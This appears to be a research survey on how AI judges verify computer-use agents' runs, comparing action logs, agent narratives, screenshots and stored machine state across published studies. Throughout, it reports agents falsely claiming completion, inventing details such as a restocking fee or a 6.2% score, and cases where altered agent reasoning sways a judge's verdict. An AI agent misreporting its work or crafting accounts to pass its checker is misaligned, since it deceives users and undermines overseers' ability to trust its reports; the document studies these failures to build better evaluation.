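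The table shows how far an approval from the trace-blind judge could be trusted when the agents worked under their default instructions.

| Agent | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of answers the trace-blind judge approved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.7% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.8% | 76.6% |

The smallest model's approved answers were correct about as often as the rest, so the judge's approval meant almost nothing. Approvals of the two larger models' answers were much more reliable, but there were few of them. The published rates imply that the judge approved only about a third of Qwen3.5-397B's correct answers and a quarter of Gemma's. Without the log, the judge has to rely on what it remembers about each project.

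The trace-aware judge found only 6.4% of all answers fully supported, although more than a third were correct. An agent that names the right file from memory gives a correct answer that its log doesn't support, and the larger models did this often. Because the two judges answered different questions, their figures can't show whether the log makes verdicts on correctness better or worse.

In one run, an agent had to find the function print_progress in the plotting library matplotlib. It listed three directories, opened no files, and named a file that doesn't contain the function. A judge can see from the log that the agent never opened the file it named, but without the log would have to know where the function is to spot the error.

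Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, reports a case in which two judges accepted an agent's description of its own search. The agent had to find out whether anyone in a simulated company had created a page involving an employee called Jamie in Confluence, the company's documentation system, on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent never retrieved it and answered that there was no such page. Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, which saw only the question and the agent's written response, scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, while Flynt's scoring program gave it 0. Kimi praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", a claim it could only have taken from the agent's response.

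Flynt suggests that this kind of failure is common, but the two judges scored only one response. Flynt also didn't test either judge with the log. The log would have shown which pages the agent opened, but a judge would still have had to work out that another page existed. The scoring program didn't have to, because it had been given the correct answer and a list of the documents that the agent should have searched. Its advantage over the judges therefore came only partly from the log.

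### Adding the agent's words to the screenshots

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the second comparison while building a judge to train agents that operate desktop and phone apps. A model had generated more than 4,000 desktop training tasks, and writing a script to check each one would have been too expensive. Instead, they used a vision model that reads the task instruction and all the screenshots from a run, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. It needs every screenshot because some tasks show success only through a change between two screens. They withheld the agent's responses because an agent can wrongly report success and mislead the judge.

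The final version of the judge also assesses each run four times, with a sampling setting that lets its answers vary, and the agent earns the reward only if all four verdicts are "success". If the verdicts were independent, a failed run that the judge mistakes for a success half the time would pass with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A successful run that the judge recognises 90% of the time would pass with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Requiring unanimity therefore raises precision but lowers recall. Yang, Su and colleagues accept the lower recall because they found that false rewards harm training more than missed ones.

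Voting removes only errors that vary between votes. If the last screenshot for order 1047 shows a misleading "Refund submitted" banner, all four votes rely on it.

To test these choices, Yang, Su and colleagues labelled a random sample of runs by hand and compared four versions of the judge.

| Screenshots | Agent's responses | Unanimous voting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one only | No | No | 47.5% | 40.4% |
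| All | No | No | 53.7% | 61.7% |
| All | Yes | No | 44.3% | 74.5% |
| All | No | Yes | 61.5% | 51.1% |

Adding the agent's responses raised the judge's recall by almost 13 percentage points and lowered its precision by more than 9. The percentages fit a sample with 47 successful runs. If the sample had that many, the judge approved 29 successful and 25 failed runs without the responses, and 35 successful and 44 failed runs with them, so failed runs made up 19 of the 25 extra approvals.

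The responses clearly made this judge more likely to approve a run. It is less clear that they made the judge worse at telling success from failure, because that depends on how many runs in the sample failed, which can't be worked out from precision and recall alone. The experiment also added the responses whole, so it can't separate the effect of the reasoning in them from the effect of a final claim of success.

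Agents trained with the three judges that saw all the screenshots differed in the same direction. They completed 24.0% of test tasks when the judge saw the agent's responses, 25.6% when it didn't, and 27.2% when it didn't and also voted. This is weak evidence about the effect of the responses, because the tests covered only three apps and a single trained agent's success rate on the full benchmark varied by about a point between repeated tests.

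*Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that changing only the agent's recorded reasoning, while keeping the actions and screenshots the same, can change a judge's verdict. Hiding what the agent wrote doesn't reliably improve a judge, however, since Advani's judges did little better, if at all, when they couldn't see the agent's closing message.

### When the account helps

An agent's reasoning can contain information about how a run is going. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained programs to predict success on τ²-bench, and estimated that a program reading only the reasoning could separate successful from failed runs of the same task with an AUROC of 0.886. This result covers one agent model, because the others in the study don't reveal their reasoning, and the paper leaves reasoning out of its main method. A program trained on labelled runs can learn which kinds of reasoning tend to come before a failure,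 which is very different from a judge accepting what the reasoning claims.

Reasoning can also explain an action that would otherwise look like a mistake. Suppose the agent refunds $45 for the $54 kettle. If its reasoning mentions a $9 restocking fee for opened items, the judge knows to look for that fee in the shop's policy and to check whether the order record lists the kettle as opened. The refund is correct if the records support both. If the policy has no such fee, the agent made it up, and its explanation shouldn't lead the judge to pass the run.

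For some tasks, a judge can't assess the run without seeing the agent's answer, because the answer is what the task asks for. Some of ZeroGUI's training tasks, for example, are impossible by design, and the agent is supposed to respond "FAIL". But the published prompt gives the judge only the instruction and the screenshots, so unless a separate rule checks for the word, the judge can't distinguish an agent that correctly gives up from one that simply stopped.

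The trained agent became worse at recognising impossible tasks. The average scores published for one of the two agents imply that its success rate on the benchmark's 30 impossible tasks fell from about 90% to 70%. Yang, Su and colleagues suggest that the judge knew too little about the software, and that false rewards made the agent overconfident. A judge that couldn't see "FAIL" would also tend to make the agent worse at recognising these tasks.

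A judge may need the agent's answer to know what the agent chose, but it still has to check that choice against the rest of the run. Sun and colleagues describe a recorded phone run in which the agent chose the wrong park. Its answer "reads well", and only a map from 18 steps before the end shows that another park was closer. Two of the three judges passed the run.

### Following a claim to the evidence

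Under Sun and colleagues' rule, a judge can use the agent's account to decide what to check, but not as proof. For order 1047, the message "I've refunded $54 to your card" contains three claims: that a refund exists, that it is for $54, and that it went to the customer's card. The judge can look for each in the tool outputs, screenshots or stored records, and leave a claim unconfirmed if they don't settle it.

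One way to test whether a judge uses an agent's statement only to find evidence is to delete the statement after the judge has found that evidence. The verdict should stay the same. The test doesn't apply if the statement is part of what the user asked for.

In *SmartSnap* (2025), the agent submits evidence with its final response, and the judge reads the response first. If the agent admits failure or says it couldn't find the information, the judge must fail the run without looking at the evidence. If the agent claims success, the judge must check the claim strictly against the evidence and trust later screenshots over earlier ones when they conflict.

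This is a sensible way to treat claims of success, but the rule for admissions is too simple for some tasks. An agent that correctly reports that a page doesn't exist or that a task is impossible will fail. A judge that sees only the evidence the agent chose to submit will also miss anything the agent left out.

Rosset and colleagues look for unsupported claims by scoring the whole rubric twice, once without the relevant screenshots and once with them. If a requirement earns points only when the screenshots are left out, the agent's account probably doesn't match what was on the screen.

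*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) goes further by running its own tests. It extracts claims from a finished run, turns them into checks, runs them and saves the results, including a list of what it couldn't resolve. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its verdicts were more accurate than those of the strongest competing judge the paper tested. The benchmark had rewarded one program that broke a condition stated in the task, and the verifier produced a test that anyone could run to show the fault. The paper's results don't show how much of the improvement comes from using the agent's claims, because running tests also gives the verifier new evidence.

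A judge that checks only the agent's claims will miss problems with anything the agent doesn't mention. If the customer asked for a refund and a change of address, and the agent's message covers only the refund, every claim in the message could be true even though the address was never changed. The judge's checklist therefore has to start from the task, as the rubric of Rosset and colleagues does. They found that when a model writes and scores a rubric in one call, it fits the requirements to what the agent did.

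## What do screenshots add?

Screenshots come from the environment, so they can contradict an agent's claims about its run. A screenshot helps a judge only if it legibly shows the decisive fact and the judge gives that fact more weight than the agent's account. Published tests suggest that a few legible screenshots help somewhat and that adding more usually changes little.

### The last page as an image or as text

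Lù and colleagues varied the evidence about the last page of a web run that they gave to a judge built on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Each version also received the agent's actions and reasoning.

| Evidence about the last page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

The screenshot alone gave the highest precision and the tree alone the highest recall. Lù and colleagues suggest that the combination did worse than the screenshot alone because the extra information distracted the judge. But the combination's precision and recall both lie between those for either source alone, so the judge may just have had a lower threshold for approving runs than it did with the screenshot alone.

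The recall result is more consistent across judges than the precision result. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL also had higher recall with the tree, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. But GPT-4o had higher precision with the tree too (69.8%, against 68.1% with the screenshot), and the other two had higher precision with the screenshot by less than a point.

Some of the judges' errors came from missing evidence. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted that claim. A screenshot of the last page might not have helped, because the layout that showed the mistake was on an earlier page.

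In another run, the judge had the evidence it needed but didn't use it. The user wanted the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent found the time but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge had the last screenshot and the list of actions. It noted that the time was on the screen and passed the run.

GPT-4o with the tree had the highest precision of the 12 judges, at 69.8%. The benchmarks' own scripted checks reached 83.8% but missed many successes. *SEAgent* (2025) later tested its own judge on the same runs and reports that this judge narrowed the gap between open models and GPT-4o.

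Judges have since reached higher precision on other sets of runs, partly because more of those runs succeeded. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 phone runs, of which 53% succeeded. Their most accurate judge had a precision of 87.6%. It recognised 96.3% of the successes and passed about 15% of the failures. At those rates, its precision would be about 70% if only 27% of the runs had succeeded, as in Lù's collection.

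In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 web, phone and desktop runs. The same calculation gives about 75% for the most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8. These newer judges miss fewer successes than GPT-4o did, but if most of an agent's runs fail, a quarter or more of the runs they approve could still be failures.

### Do earlier screens help?

Wang and colleagues compared six judges, running each on five models. They took five judges from existing benchmarks and designed a simple sixth, which sees the actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. The table gives each judge's accuracy, averaged over the five models.

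| Judge | What it sees | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its interface tree | 79.6% | 76.4–83.8% |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots from across the run, checked against sub-goals | 81.0% | 78.1–83.7% |
| AndroidArena | Mainly text: the actions and a description of each screen | 84.7% | 79.0–88.2% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | 85.5% | 80.1–90.6% |
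| Lù and colleagues | Last screenshot, list of interface elements and a summary of the steps | 86.1% | 82.8–89.3% |
| Simple judge | Up to 48 screenshots and the actions | 87.7% | 84.9–90.9% |

The judge that saw only the last screen had the lowest average. Lù and colleagues' judge also saw just one screenshot, but it had a summary of the earlier steps and came within two points of the best average. AndroidArena's judge relied mainly on text and was three points behind the best. A record of the earlier steps therefore seems useful even without images. However, the judges' instructions also differ, and A3's second judge gained little from seeing earlier screenshots.

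With GPT-5-mini, the judge that saw only the last screen recognised 61.9% of the successful runs and passed about 7% of the failed ones. The simple judge, which saw the whole run, recognised 95.1% and passed about 14%. Seeing the whole run seems to have helped GPT-5-mini confirm successes but not catch failures. The simple judge was also prompted not to be too strict or too lenient, which may explain part of the difference.

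Wang and colleagues then varied the number and resolution of the simple judge's screenshots, keeping the total amount of image data roughly constant.

| Screenshots | Resolution | Accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accuracy with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Up to 16 | 1/4 | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| Up to 48 | 1/16 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| Up to 192 | 1/64 | 82.3% | 86.6% |

The paper concludes that fewer, sharper screenshots work better than many blurred ones. This holds only up to a point, since three screenshots at full resolution did worse than 16 at quarter resolution. The last row mostly measures the effect of blur, because raising the limit to 192 added almost no new images. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots.

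Choosing screenshots more carefully didn't help on these short runs. With a limit of eight screenshots, GPT-5-mini reached 89.6% when they were evenly spaced and 89.3% when a program favoured informative moments, such as typing or a switch between apps.

The agent's reasoning and the interface trees also had small effects. With three full-resolution screenshots, adding the reasoning alone raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8%. Adding the trees alone lowered it to 86.7%, and adding both raised it to 89.9%. Qwen's accuracy never changed by more than 0.3 points. GPT-5-mini was even more accurate with 16 screenshots and neither addition, so the reasoning may have helped mainly by describing screens that the judge hadn't seen.

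### Why phone judges make mistakes

Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five borrowed judges got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, 30 of which were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen there were 78, 71 of which were failures that the judges accepted. The model therefore strongly influenced the kind of error, even when the judges' designs and the runs were the same.

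| Error type | Judges' mistake | GPT-5-mini | Qwen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the last frame | Rejected a success | 12 | 1 | The agent created a folder, then moved to another page |
| Unfamiliar success state | Rejected a success | 9 | 4 | The task was to start a chat, but the judges expected a sent message |
| Invisible state change | Rejected a success | 7 | 1 | The agent queued songs but never opened the queue |
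| Verification gap | Rejected a success | 2 | 1 | No screenshot confirmed that an account was now private |
| Superficial visual match | Accepted a failure | 8 | 17 | The agent found the right flights page but never identified the cheapest flight |
| Partial completion | Accepted a failure | 5 | 27 | The agent typed a note but didn't save it |
| Constraint violation | Accepted a failure | 5 | 27 | The agent opened a parking lot without checking that it was the nearest |

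Wang and colleagues recommend more screenshots to address judges' reliance on the last frame. But only two of the five borrowed judges were limited to the last screenshot, so if four judges were wrong about a run, at least two of them had a fuller record of the earlier screens. In these cases, some judges lacked the decisive image and others failed to use what they had.

An **invisible state change** is a change the app makes but doesn't display. In the example, the agent chose "Add to queue" from a menu for each song, but no screenshot shows the resulting queue. The annotators accepted the run and the judges rejected it. The annotators couldn't see the queue either, so they must have inferred the result from the agent's actions. They would probably have accepted the run even if the app had silently failed to add the songs. Their labels can therefore show that a judge is too strict about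 invisible changes, but can't reliably show that it is too lenient.

A **superficial visual match** occurs when the screen looks right but the task is unfinished. In the flight example, the judges counted the run as a success because the page showed the correct route, date and cabin class, but the user had asked which flight was cheapest and the agent hadn't said. Another screenshot would not have helped, because the judges had overlooked part of the request.

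The unsaved note is a less clear case. Its file name and text were correct on the screen, but the file didn't exist on the phone. A judge that knew how the app worked could have suspected this from the missing save action. Checking the phone's files would have shown that the note was missing.

### Matching screenshots to requirements

The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues tries to prevent both kinds of oversight by looking for visual evidence on each requirement separately. It works through these steps:

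1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, with a maximum number of points for each criterion. A second call checks the criteria for dependencies, so that one mistake doesn't cost points several times.
2. A model scores the run against the rubric, using only the record of the agent's actions.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
4. For each criterion, a program keeps the highest-rated screenshots, up to a fixed number. If two have the same rating, the later one takes priority.
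5. A model writes down what the selected screenshots show about each criterion. It also corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be false.
6. A model scores the rubric again with this visual evidence.
7. A model looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
8. A final call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The ratings in step 3 form a table with one row per screenshot and one column per criterion. In one task, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and then buy it on Amazon. One screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for buying it, and the last screenshot scored the reverse. Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion ensures that the judge sees both screenshots, however long the run is.

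The first round of scoring leaves out the screenshots because a model that can see them may use them to justify a claim the agent had no basis for. In one run, the verifier found that an agent had reported a 6.2% improvement in an image-captioning model's score on a standard measure, when the page on the agent's screen showed 2.8%.

The rubric yields a process score, which measures how well the agent worked:

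process score = points earned / points available

A criterion counts only if it applies to the run. For example, one task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or a report that no such flight existed. The price criterion counts only if there was such a flight. The yes-or-no verdict in step 8 is separate, because an agent can do everything right and still fail when a website requires a login the agent doesn't have.

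This procedure takes a lot of compute. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls, although many of them can run at the same time.

### What made the Universal Verifier more accurate?

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, two sets of web runs by Fara-7B, a small agent. Their own experts labelled the 140 runs in the internal set, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled the 106 in the other. The table also gives the false negative rate, the share of successful runs that a judge marks as failures.

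| Judge | Model | Internal: false positives | Internal: false negatives | Browserbase: false positives | Browserbase: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | – | – |
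| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | – | – |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Upgrading WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 removed most of its false positives on the internal set, but also made it reject many more successful runs. Rosset and colleagues therefore attribute their verifier's advantage to its design. Comparisons with the same model on the internal set support this explanation, as the verifier had fewer false positives and false negatives than the older judges with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5.2.

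The choice of model still matters a lot. With GPT-4o, the verifier passed 36% of failed runs, so its design alone doesn't bring false positives close to zero. The internal results may also overstate the verifier's accuracy, because the developers refined it on the same 140 runs.

The Browserbase results also favour the verifier because the table uses labels that the annotators could revise after seeing its verdict. They had first judged each run on their own, and they then changed 34 of their verdicts on outcomes, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. Against the original labels, the verifier had a false positive rate of 5% but a false negative rate of 62%.

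Some of these changes corrected mistakes. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, because the agent had set the filters correctly. The verifier pointed out a cheaper car visible in the results, which the annotator had missed. Other annotators may have just deferred to the verifier, and the study can't separate the two effects.

The set also contains few successful runs. The published rates are consistent with about 17 successes, so the difference between the false negative rates of 18% and 31% is roughly two runs.

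Neither set shows how much the screenshots contributed, because the verifier differs from the older judges in its rubric, choice of screenshots, two rounds of scoring and search for side effects. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubrics produced about half the improvement in kappa during development. Their ablations change the models that write and score the rubric, but not the screenshots.

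### More frames and hard runs

Sun, Cheng and colleagues did vary the screenshots separately. Their judges normally saw the last five, along with the agent's reasoning and actions for every step. Varying the number from one to sixteen moved each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no upward or downward trend. Replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point.

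Individual verdicts were less stable, and each of these changes to the images reversed 5% to 7% of them. But rerunning the same judge on identical evidence, with a setting that lets its answers vary, reversed 6% to 9%, so the reversals that followed the image changes may be only random variation.

The text mattered more than the screenshots. Removing both the reasoning and the actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Removing both lowered accuracy most on web tasks, where the text records what the agent typed and the last few screenshots often don't.

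In Sun, Cheng and colleagues' experiment, seeing the agent's narrative made judges more accurate overall, which is unsurprising when a run can last 100 steps and the judge sees five screens. The judges also accepted too many failures, with about three wrong approvals for every wrong rejection. Sun, Cheng and colleagues argue that judges rely on the narrative and that this explains why confident failures fool them, but their experiment is only indirect evidence that the narrative misleads judges. *Gaming the Judge* tested this more directly by changing only the agent's reasoning.

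Sun, Cheng and colleagues selected 284 difficult runs, mostly ones on which their human annotators had disagreed. Only 30% of these runs succeeded. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 69.7%, about the same as a judge that always answers "failure". It passed 30% of the failed runs, compared with 11% in the full collection. Qwen3-VL-30B passed 98.5% of the failed runs among the 284.

Judges had particular trouble catching failures where the agent misread the screen or performed an action wrongly. They did better with planning failures, which are easier to recognise in the text. This suggests that the hard runs require better visual evidence, or more careful use of it, but the test with one to sixteen screenshots can't confirm this because it measured average accuracy, and the hard runs make up only 28% of the collection. A gain of five points on those runs would raise the average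 by only 1.4 points, which could easily go unnoticed when the average fluctuates by two or three points.

For 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict. The pool included both strict and lenient judges, so at least one would often be right by chance. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show that the evidence was sufficient and that most judges failed to use it. The annotators, who set the correct labels, had seen every screenshot.

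### Judging from video

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge that sees the whole run but none of the agent's text. Its input is the user's instruction and a video made of up to 100 screenshots, one taken after each action. The video can therefore miss a message that appears and disappears between screenshots.

Most of a computer screen stays the same from one step to the next. To save memory, a program removes large uniform areas and patches that have barely changed since it last kept them. This made it possible to train the judge on images 720 pixels high. The 8-billion-parameter version was 84.7% accurate, compared with 81.5% for a version that used 360-pixel images. Small text and other fine details are easier to read at the higher resolution, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that judges perform worse on blurred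 images.

On the full test of 789 videos, the trained judge scored 84.7%, compared with 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro, 75.0% for GPT-5.2 and 67.7% for the model that Song and colleagues built the judge from. All four received video frames, so the comparison shows the value of training a judge for this task, but not that video is better than a few screenshots.

Song and colleagues also report that their judge clearly outperforms older methods that use only the first or last screenshot. But they trained their own judge and only prompted the others. They also apparently tested their judge on a different mix of runs. On Mac and Windows, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 75% of the runs used to test the older methods were successes, compared with only 50% of those used to test the video judge.

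The test also contains many artificial failures. In three of its four groups, most failures were made by pairing a recording of a completed task with the instruction for a different task. The judge was trained on examples made the same way. A video of the wrong task may be easier to reject than a failed run in which the agent did almost everything right.

The fourth group contains 200 attempts by real agents at ten Ubuntu tasks. The trained judge scored 82.5% on them, behind Seed-2.0 Pro at 85.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.6%. This group's labels come from scripts that check the result on the machine, so some failures may not appear in any frame.

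## What does the system's stored state add?

A judge can also inspect the machine itself, as the scripts that labelled those Ubuntu runs did. The judge can open the file the agent edited, query an app's database or read a setting to find facts that no screenshot contains. In published tests, this access usually makes judges more accurate. But a judge still has to look in the right place and understand what it finds, and some judges with full access approve half of the failed runs.

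### What a screen can hide

A screenshot can also miss results in an application that isn't open. If an agent copies a date from an email into the calendar and then returns to the email, the last screenshot doesn't show the calendar.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "partial state observability". In one of their runs, the user asked an agent to switch on Do Not Disturb mode in Ubuntu. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. No screenshot from the run showed whether the click had worked, so the judge inspected the machine and saw a notification that the mode should have suppressed. It reopened the panel, found the switch still off, and confirmed this with typed commands.

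### Persistent and volatile state

Sun and colleagues built their judge, VeriCUA, to record whether each reading from a machine is persistent or volatile. Files, database records and stored settings are persistent. A new screenshot, the current interface tree and the clipboard are volatile, because they describe the machine only at that moment. For example, text in an editor window shows what the editor contains, but the judge has to read the file to know what was saved.

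Suppose a user asks an agent to add the line "Tuesday: dentist" to a note that already contains "Monday: gym". The agent opens the note, types the line and stops without saving.

| Evidence | What it contains | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The agent typed "Tuesday: dentist" | The agent attempted the edit |
| Closing message | "I've added your dentist appointment" | The agent claims to have made the edit |
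| Last screenshot | Both lines, in the editor | The editor contains the new line |
| File after the run | "Monday: gym" | The saved note lacks the new line |
| File's modification time | An hour before the run | Nothing wrote to the file during the run |

The first three rows are consistent with each other and with a successful run. If the editor marks unsaved files with an asterisk, a careful judge could catch the failure from the screenshot, and missing it would be the judge's mistake. If the editor has no such mark, no judge can tell from these three rows whether the agent saved the note.

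When VeriCUA has access to the machine, it marks a requirement as met after one persistent observation confirms it, and as unmet only after two separate checks refute it. Otherwise the requirement stays unknown. Here, the file's contents and its modification time both refute the requirement for a new line, so VeriCUA marks it as unmet and the run fails. With only one of these checks, the requirement would stay unknown and VeriCUA would abstain.

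The stricter rule for refutations makes sense because a search can come back empty for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as the note being in another folder or under a slightly different name. VeriCUA therefore counts a failed file search as only weak evidence.

### The end state and the change from the start

A snapshot of the end state can't show whether the agent produced it. If the note already contained the dentist line before the run, the final file would look correct even if the agent had done nothing. Comparing it with the earlier file would show no change.

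The starting state also matters when a task specifies a number. In one of Sun and colleagues' phone runs, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips before reporting success. A check that a video exists would pass this run, as would a check for a recent video. Under VeriCUA's instructions, "take one video" means exactly one new video since the run began. The system saves a record of the apps' storage before each phone run, so VeriCUA can count what is new. VeriCUA rejected the run after reading the phone's media records. A script written by another model approved the run, and so did a judge that saw the last screenshot.

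A state difference compares two moments, so it misses anything the agent did and then undid, such as deleting a contact and entering it again. It also covers only the storage that someone thought to record. If the agent emailed the wrong person through an outside service, a comparison of files on the phone might not show the mistake.

### How VeriCUA finds its evidence

VeriCUA can use three sources of evidence. The first is the recording of the run, which includes its screenshots, actions and reasoning. The second is the current interface, which it can inspect by taking a new screenshot or reading the interface tree. The third is stored state, which it can inspect by reading files, querying databases and sending requests to system services.

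Before it writes requirements, VeriCUA inspects the machine to find which apps are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised. It then turns the task into requirements and marks each as essential or an additional check. It uses what it learned about the machine to decide where to look, but doesn't add conditions based on it. If notes are usually saved in a certain folder, VeriCUA checks there first, but a note saved elsewhere still counts unless the user named the folder.

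Next, VeriCUA writes at least two checks for each essential requirement where it can, preferably using different sources. A run succeeds if all essential requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. If none is unmet but some are unknown, VeriCUA abstains.

When VeriCUA has only a recording, it can't query anything. Instead, it inspects the recording up to three separate times, looking for support and then for refutations, and counts a requirement as met only if every completed inspection supports it. If the recording doesn't settle whether the requirement was met, VeriCUA uses the verdict it formed at the start from a quick look. It did so on 23% of recorded runs from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks.

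### A screenshot, a script and VeriCUA

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two other judges on AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (tasks in scientific software). All three judges used Gemini 3 Flash. The screenshot judge saw the task and the last screenshot. For the other judge, the model wrote one script per task to check the machine's state, and ran it once. The benchmarks' official checkers supplied the labels, and an abstention counted as a verdict of failure.

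| Environment | Judge | False positive rate | Recall | Accuracy | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot | 15.4% | 69.7% | 78.4% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Script | 16.9% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 90.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot | 27.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Script | 25.9% | 78.1% | 75.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 79.5% | 78% |
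| ScienceBoard | Screenshot | 24.8% | 60.0% | 71.6% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Script | 21.7% | 72.5% | 76.9% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 86.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA had by far the fewest false positives in each environment. The AndroidWorld rates don't quite match the other columns, which imply that the judges approved 6, 8 and 3 of 41 failed runs, or about 15%, 20% and 7%. Sun and colleagues counted about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld as runs that the official checker had wrongly failed.

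Using a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, barely improved the judge that saw only a screenshot. Its accuracy on AndroidWorld rose from 78.4% to 79.7%, a difference of one run out of 74. We would expect this if the screenshot often lacked the facts needed to judge the run.

But a single final screenshot is weak visual evidence. In a separate test on recorded AndroidWorld runs, a judge that saw up to six screenshots reached 91.2% accuracy, and VeriCUA reached 94.3% with no access to the phone. The two tests may not cover the same runs, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that VeriCUA's lead over the judge that saw only the last screenshot would shrink if that judge saw more of the run.

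### Queries in the wrong place

The script had full access to the machine, yet its false positive rate was close to that of the screenshot judge. Sun and colleagues explain that a model can query the wrong location if it writes a script without first inspecting the application, and that this was a particular problem with scientific software.

Such a query could wrongly approve the refund on order 1047. Suppose the shop's database stores refund requests in one table and completed refunds in another. A model that hasn't looked at the database guesses that a row in the first table means the customer got the money. The script finds the request for order 1047 and passes the run. The row is real, persistent data, but it shows only that a refund was requested, which the "Refund submitted" banner had already shown. If the model had guessed a table that the shop no longer uses, the script would have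 found nothing and rejected even a real refund.

In both cases the decisive record was available and the script didn't retrieve it, so more access wouldn't have helped.

The scripts recognised more of the successful runs than the screenshot judge did in all three environments, and were more accurate overall. The comparison doesn't show how much VeriCUA gained from inspecting the apps first because, unlike the scripts, it also had the record of the starting state on the phone, ran several checks per requirement, and could abstain.

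### What stored records add to the current screen

A narrower test compared two versions of VeriCUA on the same AndroidWorld runs. Both used the same procedure and could inspect the interface, but only one could read files and databases.

| Access | Recall | Accuracy | False positives | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | 57.6% | 77.0% | 3 of 41 | 45% | 87.9% |
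| Interface and stored state | 87.9% | 90.5% | 3 of 41 | 82% | 95.1% |

Stored state allowed VeriCUA to reach a verdict on far more runs, but it didn't reduce the number of false positives. Sun and colleagues found that data read from a file or database supported every additional correct verdict. The version with access only to the interface rarely approved a bad run because it abstained on more than half of all runs.

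Stored state also helped VeriCUA identify failed runs, though its false positives didn't change. The published rates imply that from the interface alone, it established failure in 10 of the 41 failed runs and left the others undecided or approved them. With stored state, it established failure in 29. The false positives don't reflect this improvement because an abstention counts as a failure, so both versions get credit for failed runs they leave undecided. The version with stored state is much more useful to someone who wants to know whether the agent failed, and why.

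Some of this gap probably comes from VeriCUA's rules, which give a stored record more weight than a reading of the screen. The test is also small, but its cases fit the result. In one run, the user asked for songs to play in a certain order. The screenshot judge and the script both marked the run as failed, but VeriCUA passed it after finding the queue in the player's database. Changes like this, which the screen doesn't show, had misled the phone judges of Wang and colleagues, and a database query can confirm whether they happened.

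Stored state doesn't replace visual evidence either, because a judge can learn from a database that a photo exists but has to look at the photo to know what is in it. Sun and colleagues ran VeriCUA several times on a larger set of phone runs and combined the verdicts. Three passes that relied on code and structured data agreed with the labels on about 81% of runs. Adding a pass that could look at screenshots and image files raised this to 87%, and a visual pass still helped when they kept the total number of passes the same.

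### False reports and abstentions

Across the three environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent had falsely reported completion, more than either of the other judges. The script did worst on ScienceBoard, where it rarely rejected a false report, yet its false positive rate over all failed runs was only 21.7%. In most of those failed runs, the agent must therefore not have claimed completion, which makes them easier to reject. A judge's overall false positive rate can look acceptable even if the judge accepts most of the false claims.

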